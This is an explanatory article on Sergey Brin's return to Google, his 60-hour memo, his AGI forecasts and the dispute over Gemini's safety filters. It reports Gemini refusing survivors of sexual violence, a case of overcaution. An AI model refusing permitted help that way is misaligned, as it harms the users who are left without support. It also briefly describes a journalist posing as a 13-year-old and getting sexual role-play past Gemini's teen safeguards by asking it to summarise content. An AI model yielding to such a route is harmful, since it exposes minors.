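# Sergey Brin's return to Google and his remarks on the race to AGI

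## Brin's path back to Google, 1998 to 2024

Sergey Brin is an American computer scientist who founded Google with Larry Page in 1998. He left his last executive post at the end of 2019 but gradually returned, and by mid-2023 he was spending three or four days a week in Google's offices with the researchers building Gemini, the company's family of AI models and the chatbot of the same name. He has no executive title, but he sits on the board and, together with Page, holds a majority of the shareholder votes. He has pressed Google to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before its rivals do, most famously in a 2025 memo that recommended a 60-hour working week. AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though people who use the term define the threshold differently.

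### From Stanford to the Alphabet board

Brin arrived at Stanford in 1993 as a doctoral student. Page was studying the links between web pages and Brin was working on data mining. The two projects led to PageRank, which ranks a page by the pages that link to it. They first planned to license it. In *Google Origins and AI Futures*, a talk for the centenary of Stanford's engineering school, Brin (2025) recalled asking the web company Excite for $1.6 million, without success. He never finished the doctorate and said he was technically still on leave.

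In 2015 Google became a subsidiary of a new parent company, Alphabet, with Page as chief executive and Brin as president. Both men stepped down on 3 December 2019, and Sundar Pichai, who already ran Google, took over Alphabet too. *A letter from Larry and Sergey* compared the founders to "proud parents" who would give advice without daily nagging. Alphabet (2019) announced that they would remain shareholders and board members.

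Brin's shares matter more than his advice. Alphabet's Class B stock carries ten votes a share, against one for Class A, and Brin and Larry Page hold most of it. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal, put their joint control at 52% of the votes on less than 11% of the stock. Shareholders elect directors every year and can remove them without cause, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). By voting together, Page and Brin can therefore choose the board, which appoints the chief executive. Brin cannot do this alone, but a manager who turns down one of his suggestions is refusing one of the two people who together could replace the chief executive.

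How this works day to day is harder to see from outside, but Brin gave one example on stage in Miami in May 2025, in an interview that The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. He had found a rule on an internal web page that barred Google's engineers from using Gemini to write code. He fought the people responsible, got nowhere for what he called a shocking period of time, and then asked his own boss to deal with them. Google then dropped the rule. When an interviewer pointed out that his founder's shares made him the boss, Brin answered that his manager had been very supportive.

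### Two statements on AI, 2017 and 2018

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2017, Brin said he had paid no attention to AI, because anyone who trained as a computer scientist in the 1990s "knew that AI didn't work" (World Economic Forum, *Google co-founder Sergey Brin*, 2017). People had tried and given up on neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting a large number of internal numerical weights.

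The admission is striking because Brin oversaw the work. He ran Google X, the company's division for long-shot projects, which included a neural network group called Google Brain. Kuo (2017), in *An Insight, An Idea with Sergey Brin*, relates how Jeff Dean, one of the group's leaders, told Brin in 2011 that the computer had made a picture of a cat, and how Brin brushed him off. When Brin told the story at Stanford in 2025, he described a program that could tell cats from dogs. By 2017 Google Brain's work had reached nearly every main Google product. Having been so wrong, Brin concluded that nobody knew the limits of these systems and that accurate forecasts were impossible. On jobs, he hoped that people relieved of mundane tasks would find more creative and meaningful things to do.

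Fifteen months later, in April 2018, Brin took his turn writing Alphabet's annual letter to shareholders, the *2017 Founders' Letter*. It came out during a public quarrel over what technology companies were doing to society, and Bloomberg's *Alphabet's Brin Stresses Humility in Midst of Big Tech Backlash* (2018) described the letter as sombre for a genre known for its whimsy. Brin called the "new spring" in AI the most significant development in computing in his lifetime and gave much of the credit to cheap computation. The Pentium II processors of Google's first year performed about 100 million arithmetic operations a second. The graphics chips of 2018 performed about 20 trillion, some 200,000 times as many, and Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, reached 180 trillion.

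He then turned to the risks, asking how AI would affect employment, how people could understand what these systems were doing "under the hood," whether they were fair, whether they might manipulate people, and whether they were safe. His safety concerns ranged from science-fiction fears of sentient machines to the testing of self-driving cars.

His answer to what Google should do was mostly a list of things it had already started. Pulse's *Silicon Valley has outgrown the time of being 'wide-eyed and idealistic'* reprinted the four safety initiatives he named:

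- *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Olah (2016), in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, presented it as a way to move the subject from speculation to practical machine learning research.
- DeepMind Ethics & Society, which the London laboratory DeepMind, a Google company since 2014, set up to study AI's social effects. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, argued that technologists must answer for the social impact of their work.
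- PAIR, Google's People+AI Research initiative.
- The Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum that DeepMind and Google founded with Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft, as DeepMind's *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society* explains.

Brin also wrote that Google must develop its products with increasing care, that he expected Alphabet to lead the field ethically as well as technically, and that it had to proceed with "deep responsibility, care, and humility". These aims sound sincere but commit the company to very little. All four initiatives produce research or discussion, and none could hold back a product. CNBC (2018) noted that Brin did not mention Google's contract to help the Pentagon interpret drone video, which thousands of employees had signed a petition against.

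The letter also leaves out the most consequential AI research Google published that year, although Brin listed a dozen or so of the company's machine learning achievements, down to suggested email replies and YouTube captions.

### The transformer and the missed lead

In 2017 a group of Google researchers published the transformer, the neural network design that today's language models use. Earlier language networks read a passage one word at a time and kept a running summary, which tended to lose information from the beginning of a long text. A transformer uses a calculation called attention to weigh each word directly against the others, and in training it can do this for all the words at once. That suits chips that perform many calculations in parallel, and it let developers train much larger models on much more text. Brin said in Miami that images, text and speech used to need different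 kinds of network, and that nearly all of this work has since moved to transformers.

OpenAI, a San Francisco AI company, built its GPT models on the design and released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Fortune's *Google cofounder Sergey Brin said he was ‘spiraling’ before returning to work* (2025), the release caught Google off guard after Google Brain and DeepMind had led the field for years. In All-In's *In conversation with Sergey Brin* (2024), an interview at a technology conference, Brin agreed that Google had been "quite a ways behind" when ChatGPT appeared.

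Brin gave his fullest explanation in the Stanford talk, where he said Google had "messed up". It did not take the transformer paper seriously enough and so put too little into scaling up the computation behind it, he said, and it was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". OpenAI "ran with it", which he called a very smart insight. He added that some of the people who had that insight came from Google, including Ilya Sutskever, who had left to help found OpenAI.

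Brin was president of Alphabet for the first two and a half years of the period he was describing, so the "we" in his admission of underinvestment includes him. In the same answer, he also described Google as a big investor in computing over many years. He most likely meant that Google had the machines but did not devote enough of them to ever larger language models.

He had described a similar fear to All-In a year earlier, saying Google was "too timid to deploy" its language models, "for a lot of good reasons", because they made mistakes and said embarrassing things. He concluded that a company should accept some embarrassments, warn users that the system will sometimes be badly wrong, and let them experiment. The timidity looks much like the care he had promised shareholders in the 2018 letter, but he attributed it to the prospect of looking foolish and did not mention any worry that the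 models might do harm.

Brin also told the Stanford audience that Google had kept three strengths. It had a long history of neural network research, going back to Dean and Google Brain. It had its own chips, which it began to design about twelve years earlier after trying graphics processors and then reprogrammable chips. And it had data centres on a scale that he thought only Amazon and a very few others could match. He argued that hardly any company has all three. Alphabet was by then rolling out the seventh generation of its TPU, which supports the claim about chips. But Google had most of these assets in November 2022 as well, and was still taken by surprise. They help to explain how it caught up, though they have not kept it in front. CTech reported that Gemini led briefly in November 2025 and then fell behind again, and by April 2026 Brin was urging hundreds of employees to move faster.

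### The return of 2023

In April 2023, as part of its response to ChatGPT, Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind into a single laboratory, Google DeepMind. Demis Hassabis led it until August 2026, and Koray Kavukcuoglu has led it since. In May 2023 Google announced Gemini, which was still in training, as its answer to OpenAI's GPT-4.

That July the Wall Street Journal reported on Brin's work there. According to the summary in *Sergey Brin taking more active AI role at Google* (Li, 2023), he came in three or four days a week, worked in the building where the AI teams sat, called weekly discussions of new research, and intervened in the hiring of sought-after researchers. Pichai encouraged him, according to a person familiar with the chief executive's thinking. Brin also discussed "loss curves", the graphs that show how a model's errors fall during training, according to a passage from the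 Journal quoted in Slashdot's *Sergey Brin Is Back in the Trenches at Google* (2023).

Brin also wrote some code. In Miami he described his submissions as minor changes of the kind an engineer has to make to get access to a system and run basic experiments. Yet Google's December 2023 technical paper on Gemini listed him as a "core contributor", according to Business Insider's *Sergey Brin Says Google 'Definitely Messed Up'*. If his description is right, the credit must rest mainly on the discussions and recruiting. He told The Singju Post's interviewers that he later followed the work more closely. Around 2024 he was close to pre-training, the large initial run in which a model learns from data, and in 2025 he moved on to post-training, which shapes how it reasons and answers. Hassabis told Fortune (2026) that the founders' hands-on return had "been fantastic" and helped to secure the resources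 for training large models. He has reason to speak well of a controlling shareholder, but the point about resources is plausible.

Brin said he came back because he had never known such a revolutionary time in computer science and "didn't want to miss out". He was speaking in August 2023 at a hackathon at AGI House, a mansion in Hillsborough, south of San Francisco, where founders of AI companies live and work. Heath obtained a recording of the remarks and reported them in *Why Google's co-founder left retirement to work on AI*.

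Brin gave a less cheerful account at Stanford. He had planned to study physics in cafés, but the pandemic closed them, and he felt himself "spiraling" and losing his sharpness. When a few colleagues began going into the office again, he joined them and gradually spent more of his time on what became Gemini. In Miami he added that a man from OpenAI had asked him at a party what he was doing at the greatest moment in the history of computer science. Brin thought the man was right, though he had already started going into the office by then.

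All of these reasons concern Brin's own curiosity rather than Google's predicament. Heath, however, dates the change to the end of 2022, when the company had to respond to ChatGPT. The accounts are reasonably consistent if Brin came back out of boredom and then found, after ChatGPT, that Google badly wanted him there.

### AGI House, March 2024

Brin spoke at AGI House again on 2 March 2024, to developers who were trying out a new model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Days earlier, Google had paused Gemini's image generator because it produced historically inaccurate pictures of people, including racially diverse Nazis. In *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported similar complaints about images of popes and medieval Vikings, a $90 billion fall in Alphabet's market value, and a memo in which Pichai called the results "completely unacceptable".

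"We definitely messed up on the image generation," Brin said, blaming a lack of thorough testing. Users had also begun to probe Gemini's written answers. Brin said Google had not intended these to lean left and did not fully understand why they did in many cases. He added that any company's model would produce some strange far-left statements if people pushed it hard enough. According to Brin, a week of corrections had made Gemini "at least 80% better", but that figure covered only the test cases Google had chosen, so it gives little idea of how the model behaved elsewhere.

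*Sergey Brin on Gemini 1.5 Pro (Goldfish)* (Thompson, 2024) includes a machine transcript of the session, with remarks that most news reports passed over. Brin explained that Gemini 1.5 Pro had started as an experiment and came out so much stronger than expected that Google did not want to wait before letting people try it. He acknowledged that nobody had thoroughly tested this model for political slant either, though he did not expect much of one. He was therefore inviting the room to try a model that had not had the testing he regretted skipping for the image generator. Gemini 1.5 Pro was a far smaller risk, since this was a trial among developers with its limits stated openly, and its release follows the policy he would defend to All-In that autumn. The image generator is an awkward case for that policy because Google released it too quickly, fifteen months after being too slow with chatbots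 in 2022.

An audience member asked whether these models would always be black boxes, the "under the hood" problem of Brin's 2018 letter. Brin thought people could learn to understand them with a great deal of time and study, but said that most of the effort went into finding out why a model failed at something. Another guest asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does that work better still. Brin found the idea very exciting, but he had not yet seen a complex program improve itself without human guidance. With human help, he would use Gemini on its own code "even today". When asked whether he wanted to build AGI, he remarked that people mean different things by the term, then said yes. He was drawn to the models' reasoning.

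Several people asked for career advice. One said the head of the chipmaker Nvidia had called coding finished as a career. Brin saw no special reason to avoid programming, since AI seemed likely to help in a whole range of occupations and he thought programming was probably among the harder tasks for a language model. When the next questioner asked about IT security, he suggested seeing a fortune teller.

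When a Stanford dean asked him the question in December 2025, on behalf of undergraduates who had not yet chosen a major, Brin no longer described coding as hard for AI. He said Google used AI heavily for its own programming, and even for ideas about algorithms. His advice had barely changed. He had chosen computer science out of passion and would not drop it just because AI had become decent at coding. He also warned against switching to comparative literature, which he said AI was probably even better at. He reasoned that a faulty line of code can stop a program from working, while a wrong sentence in an essay does little damage.

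## The February 2025 memo to the Gemini staff

On the evening of 26 February 2025, Brin posted a memo of about 450 words to the employees who work on Gemini. The New York Times first reported the memo in *Google’s Sergey Brin Asks Workers to Spend More Time In the Office* (2025), and The Verge then published the full text in *Google’s cofounder tells AI staff to stop ‘building nanny products’*. Most of the headlines were about the 60-hour week, which was only one of the memo's nine points.

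### What Brin asked for

Brin began by praising two years of work on Gemini. He then warned that competition had accelerated and that "the final race to AGI is afoot", though he did not define AGI. He thought Google had everything it needed to win but would have to "turbocharge" its efforts.

His first point was about code. AGI would come with "takeoff, when the AI improves itself", he wrote, probably with a lot of human help at the start. Much of the work of building a model is programming, so a model that programs well can speed up work on its successor. Brin therefore wanted Gemini to perform well on Google's own software, and the staff to use it to become the most efficient programmers and AI scientists in the world. This kind of recursive self-improvement may also explain the word "final", since a company whose AI speeds up its research could turn a small lead into a large one, though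 Brin did not say so.

Google struggled to do this, partly because of an internal ban on coding with Gemini that Brin had to fight. 404 Media reported in 2026 that employees were still sharing jokes about Google's AI, including its internal coding tool, Jetski. Jokes are weak evidence of how well a tool works, but TechRadar's *‘We must urgently bridge the gap’* reported that by April of that year Brin himself was telling staff to close a gap with a rival's coding model.

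Brin wrote that "in my experience" about 60 hours a week is "the sweet spot of productivity". He said some people put in a lot more, but they can burn out or lose creativity. Others worked less than 60 hours, and a few did "the bare minimum to get by". He said this last group was unproductive and could demoralise everyone else. He recommended coming to the office at least every weekday, because he thought people communicate far better in person than by video. He also said colleagues on the same project should sit together, with as few reporting lines as possible between cities and countries.

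Several of Brin's points were about research methods. He wrote that staff should not train a separate version of a model for a job it can do from a written instruction. He wanted a single model that people could prompt for different uses. He considered LoRA, which adapts a model by training a small set of additional weights, needlessly complex. He also wanted internal tools to be fast, and said nobody should wait 20 minutes for a short program to run on Google's computing system. Researchers, he wrote, should try many ideas in small experiments and keep the ones whose advantage grows as the model gets bigger. In his view, people who work only at large scale tend to make minor adjustments and tune their models to the tests.

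He ended the memo by writing that Google could not "keep building nanny products" because they were "overrun with filters and punts of various kinds". A punt is an answer that avoids the question. He wanted Google to build capable products and trust its users more.

### A recommendation and its reception

The memo did not change company policy. Google still required three days a week in the office, the Times reported, and a spokeswoman declined to comment. Ma (2025) added in *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week* that Google had recently told staff on some unnamed teams to come in more often. Brin sent the memo to hundreds of people in Google DeepMind, not to the whole company. The Times took his remark about burnout as a warning against working more than 60 hours, though in the full text it is closer to an observation about people who work far more.

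Still, Brin's voting power and his rebuke to colleagues who did too little gave staff good reason to treat his recommendation as more than a recommendation. Futurism called the office request a heavy-handed suggestion, coming after more than 13,000 layoffs in recent years. The Verge found it remarkable that the memo came from Brin rather than Hassabis. Some employees pointed out to The Verge that Brin was in effect recommending 12-hour days after he and Page had walked away in 2019, just before the AI boom.

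CTV News' *Google co-founder wants employees to work 60 hours a week in office* collected reactions from LinkedIn. Catherine Eadie, who teaches about mental health at work, called such a week "burnout waiting to happen". The chief operating officer of an analytics company replied that Brin was "just being honest", because successful people have always worked long hours. That defence proves little, since plenty of unsuccessful people work long hours too. The request was certainly far from normal. The average American employee worked 42.9 hours a week in 2024, according to Gallup figures in Kelly's *A 60-hour week to ramp up AI development?*

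Other critics thought Brin was asking engineers to work themselves out of a job. Gizmodo, in *Google's Sergey Brin Says Engineers Should Work 60-Hour Weeks in Office*, compared him to a manager who asks a senior employee to train a younger, cheaper replacement. It also gave the usual reply, that AI will create more work for engineers because companies will build products they never had time for, and warned that executives have financial reasons to exaggerate how many people AI can replace.

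The reply is reasonable for software in general, where demand may well grow as programming gets cheaper. It is less convincing for the memo's recipients. Brin expected AI to need a lot of human help "initially", which implies that it will need less later, and the recipients were the people providing that help.

### Do 60-hour weeks pay?

Brin cited his own experience for the 60-hour figure. Better evidence comes from British munitions factories in the First World War, where men commonly worked 70 to 90 hours a week. The government set up a committee in 1915 to study how such hours affected workers' health and output, and Pencavel (2014) reanalysed the records in *The Productivity of Working Hours*.

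His main data are 122 weekly observations of four groups of workers in a large factory, mostly from 1916. They cover about 100 women turning fuze bodies, 40 women milling screw threads, 56 men sizing fuze bodies and 15 youths boring caps. Most munitions workers earned piece rates, so the factories kept good records of their output. Average hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 a week. They varied with the army's demand for shells, but also with holidays, illness and shortages of material.

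Pencavel treats a worker's effective labour as hours multiplied by effort per hour, which can change as hours get longer. To measure this, he fitted a curve with two parts that join smoothly at 49 hours. Below 49 hours, output rose in proportion to hours. Above that point, each extra hour added less than the one before. Weekly output peaked at about 63 hours, and workers produced about as much in 70 hours as in 56.

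Whether this supports Brin depends on what he meant by productivity. His figure of 60 hours is close to 63, and total output was still rising slowly at 60. But economists usually mean output per hour, which was highest at 49 hours. On Pencavel's fitted curve, the sixtieth hour added only about a fifth as much as an hour below the threshold. Lengthening the week from 49 to 60 hours, an increase of 22%, raised output by roughly 13%.

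The longest weeks often included Sunday work, and Pencavel found that working without a day off reduced output by about 10% for the same number of hours. After he adjusted for this, the workweek with the highest output rose to 68 hours, and the sixtieth hour produced about two-fifths as much as an early one. The adjusted figures are the fairer comparison for Google employees who keep their weekends free.

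Those employees would, however, be working 12 hours a day. Pencavel cites an American study of more than ten thousand workers in which those who worked at least 12 hours a day had a 37% higher injury rate. Another study linked hospital nurses' shifts of more than 12 hours to more errors. Nursing is closer to research than shell-making in one respect, because a brief lapse of attention can do far more harm than the loss of a few minutes' work. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, also examined whether a long week leaves too little time to recover and so harms the next week's work. If so, 60 hours makes more sense as a short push before a deadline than as a permanent routine.

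It is uncertain how far this applies to AI researchers. Pencavel expected the threshold to differ between jobs, and he found no clear threshold among 43 women who cut heavy shell forgings, though most of them worked 45 hours or less. His sample is small, the workers were supporting a war, and people too ill to work dropped out of the figures, which may hide some of the fatigue. Someone absorbed in a research problem might keep up their effort for longer than a machinist boring caps. But fatigue might do more harm in research, because a tired researcher may choose a bad experiment and waste weeks of computing time, while a tired machinist makes fewer fuzes that day.

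Newer evidence from office work is inconclusive. Collewet and Sauermann (2017) used 33,123 daily records of call-centre agents and found that when an agent worked 1% more hours in a day, they handled about 0.9% more calls, with no threshold. But they studied daily hours, and answering calls is more like piecework than research. Neither they nor Pencavel could assign hours at random, so factors other than hours may explain part of both results. Surveys of programmers are even less useful for judging the 60-hour figure. Kelly cites one by the software company JetBrains in which nearly three-quarters of developers had experienced burnout at some point, but that does not show how many hours caused it.

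Brin's number is therefore a plausible guess at where extra hours stop adding much to a week's output, but people probably work most efficiently at fewer hours. Kelly suggested that Google might do better to hire more developers. But recruiting and training a person costs the same however many hours they work, which gives employers a reason to prefer longer weeks. Because experienced AI researchers are scarce and expensive, this may be the best argument for Brin's position, though he did not make it.

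### The dispute over filters

The two main ways to stop a chatbot from giving a harmful answer are to train the model to refuse and to add a filter, a separate program that checks the user's message and the model's reply. Google's *Safety settings*, a guide for outside developers who build on Gemini, explains that its filters estimate how likely a text is to contain harassment, hate speech, or sexually explicit or dangerous content, and block it if the probability is above a level the developer chooses. Other protections are permanent, and Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists child exploitation, cyberattacks and dangerous weapons among the harms they cover.

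A filter that blocks text based on how likely it is to be unsafe can miss the most severe text. In Google's example, the filter might rate "The robot punched me" as more likely to be unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although many people would consider the second more severe. A strict setting will therefore block some harmless text, and a loose one may let through something serious.

An incident in May 2025, about ten weeks after the memo, shows how needless refusals can harm users. Jack Darcy, an Australian software developer, was building a service for survivors of sexual violence. According to Techzine's *Google’s new AI model harms victim support*, an update to Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to override the filter settings that such apps relied on. In a complaint on Google's developer forum, *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, Darcy wrote that survivors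 who reached out for help were getting refusals or boilerplate. Darcy was also negotiating a contract with Google and so had money at stake, but the complaint is easy to believe, because a system that treats every mention of sexual violence as a danger will fail the people who most need to talk about it.

Brin's word "nanny" suggests that he also objected to condescension. The *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), Google's public summary of the model and its test results, acknowledges that the model's replies could still come across as "preachy".

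The case against loosening the filters is that Google should not simply trust some users. In spring 2025 a journalist registered a Gemini account for an imaginary 13-year-old and, despite Gemini's extra safeguards for teenagers, reportedly got sexual role-play out of it, partly by asking the chatbot to summarise content, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1157*. Other users may want help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and some may be thinking of harming themselves. In its *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*, Google aims to be "maximally helpful" but rules out instructions for suicide and self-harm.

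These cases are compatible because an adult survivor of abuse and a 13-year-old need different treatment, and better filters would help both. Brin did not say which filters he was complaining about, and dropping a lecture from an answer about politics is very different from dropping a check on weapons advice. The Verge wrote that he was apparently pushing to remove Gemini's guardrails and noted that he had attended Donald Trump's inauguration with Pichai. But Brin's text does not mention politics and is too short to show how far he wanted to loosen the filters.

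Google began loosening its filters before the memo. An older version of its developer guide described a default setting that blocked anything with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. In September 2024, Google announced in *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* that it would no longer apply these filters by default to its newest models and would leave the choice to developers. The programmer Simon Willison called this "a welcome change". That December, Android Authority's *Gemini could soon give you more control over potentially unwanted output* (2024) reported signs that Google was preparing a content filter that app users could adjust.

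More changes followed the memo. For cloud customers, the adjustable filters are off by default from Gemini 2.5 Flash onwards, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. In June 2025 Google wrote that its new models were "more willing to engage" with requests that earlier ones may have wrongly refused. In automated tests, the model broke Google's content rules more often than Gemini 2.0 Flash did, by 8.7 percentage points for text and 12.9 for questions about images. Google's reviewers found that the additional failures were overwhelmingly false alarms or minor, mostly sexual or hateful material that testers had explicitly requested, often for fiction. A separate team at Google found about the same level of safety as before.

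These changes are in the direction Brin wanted, but Google has not attributed any of them to him, and the September 2024 decision suggests that the company was already heading that way. Google now also measures needless refusals as a fault. Its *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (February 2026) reports keeping "unjustified refusals low" while slightly improving safety overall. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports that unjustified refusals rose by 0.84 percentage points over the previous version. Google still described the level as low, and it released the model with updated safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

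## Predictions of AGI and the claim that threats improve AI models

In February 2025, Brin told the Gemini staff that the final race to AGI had begun, but he didn't say when he expected AGI to arrive. He gave a date three months later, when an interviewer asked him.

On 20 May 2025, Alex Kantrowitz, host of the Big Technology Podcast, was about to interview Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis at I/O, Google's annual developer conference. Kantrowitz recalls in *Demis Hassabis and Sergey Brin on AI Scaling, AGI Timeline, Robotics* (2025) that Brin walked in just beforehand and joined as a surprise guest. Near the end, Kantrowitz asked both men whether AGI would arrive before or after 2030. Brin complained that the question put it "on that fine line" but chose before, while Hassabis said "just after". Hassabis joked that he had better go back and work harder, and Brin replied, "I can ask for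 it. He needs to deliver it," according to The Singju Post's transcript.

### Why the two dates differ

Earlier in the session, Hassabis had defined AGI as a system that can do everything the human brain's architecture has proved capable of, including the work of Einstein, Mozart and Marie Curie. He preferred the term typical human intelligence for the ability to do what a typical person can, which he said would matter a great deal to the economy. An AGI would also have to be consistent, in his view. He said anyone could find an obvious flaw in a 2025 chatbot within minutes, such as a mistake in school mathematics, but a team of experts should need a couple of months to find one in an AGI.

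Brin did not define AGI that day beyond calling it "kind of a spectrum". Hassabis later explained that he sets a high bar for AGI, in *Google DeepMind C.E.O. Demis Hassabis on Living in an A.I. Future* (2025), an episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork released three days after the session.

People can predict different dates for AGI just because they define it differently. Suppose two researchers both expect AI to do almost any desk job as well as a typical employee by 2029, and to produce physics at Einstein's level by 2032. If one defines AGI by the first ability and the other by the second, their predictions will be three years apart. More evidence about AI would not close that gap, because they already agree on what will happen.

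The before-or-after question may also have exaggerated the gap, since two people with nearly the same estimate can give opposite answers. Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2030, according to the Marketing AI Institute. Someone with that estimate could reasonably answer either way. Hassabis had also told Kantrowitz that AGI was five to ten years away, which puts "just after" 2030 at the early end of his range. Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* is a fair summary of both men's views.

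A weakness of the explanation from definitions is that nobody knows what standard Brin had in mind. The best clue is his February memo, in which he tied AGI to the moment when AI improves itself. An AI could plausibly do that before it could match both Einstein and Mozart, so his standard may well have been lower. VentureBeat suggested that Brin also differed from Hassabis in caring more about Google's competitive position than about scientific precision. His remarks about the race reasonably support that reading, but his answers about how to build AGI were as technical as Hassabis's.

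### Scale, new algorithms and the "very first AGI"

Kantrowitz asked whether progress would come from bigger data centres or from new ideas. Hassabis said Google should pursue both, pushing known techniques to their limit while working on ideas that might bring a tenfold leap six months or a year later. He thought AGI might need one or two more breakthroughs.

Brin agreed, but guessed that better algorithms would matter more than more computing power. His example was the n-body problem, which involves calculating how objects move under one another's gravity. He said better algorithms had helped more with this problem than better computers had, even with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

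He did not go through the arithmetic, but it shows why he found the example persuasive. The obvious method calculates the gravitational pull between every pair of objects. With *n* objects there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, or about 500 billion for a million stars. Later methods treat a distant cluster of stars as a single mass, so the work grows roughly as *n* log *n*, or about 20 million steps for a million stars. Ignoring overheads, that makes them 25,000 times faster. Computers that doubled in speed every two years would take almost 30 years to match that speedup.

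AI may not follow the same pattern. The n-body problem has a known correct answer and a way to reach it with less computation, whereas an AI researcher often cannot tell how good an idea is without running it on a large number of chips. Brin's own account of how Google lost its lead also suggests that computing power matters, since he says the company invented the transformer and then gave it too little.

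Both men expected a lot from models that reason before they answer. Hassabis compared versions of DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo and AlphaZero with thinking turned on and off. They reached about master level when they played their first idea, and far beyond world-champion level when they could think first. The difference was more than 600 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, which means the stronger version should take about 97% of the points in a long match. Brin recalled that matching the stronger version by training alone would have taken about 5,000 times as much training. Hassabis warned that the real world is much harder to model than a board game, and that small errors in a model can compound over a long plan.

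A week earlier, Google DeepMind had announced AlphaEvolve, a system that designs better algorithms, including some for training language models. Kantrowitz asked Hassabis whether he was trying to cause an intelligence explosion, meaning runaway self-improvement. "No, not an uncontrolled one," Hassabis said. He agreed that a self-improvement loop could speed things up. AlphaZero had taught itself chess and Go from random play in less than a day, but those games have fixed rules, and Hassabis did not know whether the approach would work in a messier world. Brin did not answer Kantrowitz's question.

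Kantrowitz then asked Brin whether the race was why he had returned to Google. Brin said it was not, but added that "we fully intend that Gemini will be the very first AGI". In its headline, VentureBeat overstated this aim as a declaration that Google would build the first AGI.

Brin had also played down the importance of reaching AGI first. Asked whether one company would reach AGI and end the game, he supposed that one company or country would get there first, but thought several might arrive at about the same time. He said AI companies constantly leapfrog one another, and each advance encourages the others. That is hard to reconcile with the "final race" of his memo, since a race in which several companies or countries finish close together may not settle much. Hassabis gave a different reason to care about the first systems, saying they could become the basis for many later ones if their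 builders made them safe and reliable.

### Brin at AGI House, June 2026

Brin returned to AGI House at the start of June 2026 to open a day of building with Google's models, and took audience questions for nearly half an hour. Several reports published over the following three weeks evidently describe this one session rather than separate interviews. CEOInterviews.AI's transcript, *Sergey Brin* (2026), is dated 3 June. Yara's *谢尔盖·布林现身"开放麦"* (2026) gives a Chinese version with the same questions in the same order. Liang's *Google co-founder says AGI's missing piece is the physical world, not language* (2026) calls the session Brin's first public appearance since his return, but he had already appeared in Miami, at I/O and at Stanford.

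One questioner remarked that many people expected AGI within a year or two and asked Brin how he pictured Google in three years. Brin joked about the question and talked about how much of the Gemini team's effort now went into using AI to build AI. He gave no new date for AGI and did not change the prediction he had made at I/O.

Yara reports that Brin tends to think of AGI as AI that can improve itself, though he thought AI that can do anything a person can might be the more correct definition. He said this second kind of AI has to understand the physical world and imagine what would happen if it acted. He considered world models essential for that. These systems learn to predict how a scene will change, and Brin described them as basically video models.

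Liang's headline therefore fits only one of Brin's two definitions. An AI that designs and trains its successor might work entirely in software, without handling physical objects. Having two definitions also makes Brin's 2030 prediction hard to score. If AI is running its own research by the end of 2029 but still cannot repair a sink, he would be right by the definition he prefers but wrong by the one he thinks may be more correct.

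Brin guessed that something close to a transformer could reach AGI, because the design had already been used for so much beyond its original purpose. But it had also changed a great deal since the 2017 paper. Many models now use a "mixture of experts", for example, in which only some parts of the network process any given piece of text. His guess could cover many designs, since he did not say how much a transformer could change and still count as one.

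He was surprised by how far specialised systems had merged into general ones. He said protein folding still needed its own model, but Gemini could now match the best systems in mathematics. Training a model to write code also made it better at mathematical reasoning, and learning to process images helped it with geometry problems written in words. These gains are evidence for his side of the argument about the route to AGI because they suggest that one broad model can gain abilities that developers once had to build separately.

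Another guest proposed defining superintelligence as the ability to solve NP-complete problems quickly. These include a version of the travelling salesman's problem, which asks whether any route through a list of cities is shorter than a given length. Brin thought the definition odd. Most computer scientists believe that no fast general method for solving these problems exists, he said, and if they are right, no system could find one, however intelligent. He took superintelligence to mean being smarter than humans.

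When someone asked what would come after AGI, Brin had no answer and said, "if you can answer that, you'll have a fantastic company on your hands." *Google's Sergey Brin Sees A Path To AGI But Not Beyond It* (Montti, 2026) makes this its main point. Brin had already told Kantrowitz that nobody knew what the world would look like in ten years, and had said much the same about forecasting at Davos in 2017. He was more willing to talk about what people would still do. He pointed out that chess players did not give up when a computer beat Garry Kasparov, and that the best Go players improved after facing AlphaGo.

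Hassabis sounded bolder that month in a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published. He said people would look back in ten years and realise they had been "standing in the foothills of the singularity", a supposed point at which AI advances too fast for anyone to foresee what follows. He also said AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster.

Brin said at AGI House that even Google does not know exactly where Gemini's limits are. As an example, he cited the discovery that a model reasons better if it is first told to think step by step. "That just seems like the dumbest thing ever," he said, yet it worked. A year earlier, he had claimed that threats also improve AI models' performance.

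### "If you threaten them"

During the All-In interview in Miami in May 2025, one of the hosts said that he gets "sassy" with Gemini and that this seems to help. Brin called it "a weird thing" and said that "all models tend to do better if you threaten them", not just Google's. He added, "like, with physical violence." He said people feel weird about this, "so we don't really talk about that". He later gave an example of such a threat, saying, "Historically, you just say, like, oh, I'm going to kidnap you."

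This was banter, and Brin hedged it with "tend to" and "historically", which may mean he had older models in mind. But he seems to have meant it as a fact about how models behave, and he applied it to all of them. He did not mention any experiment or say which tasks improved or by how much.

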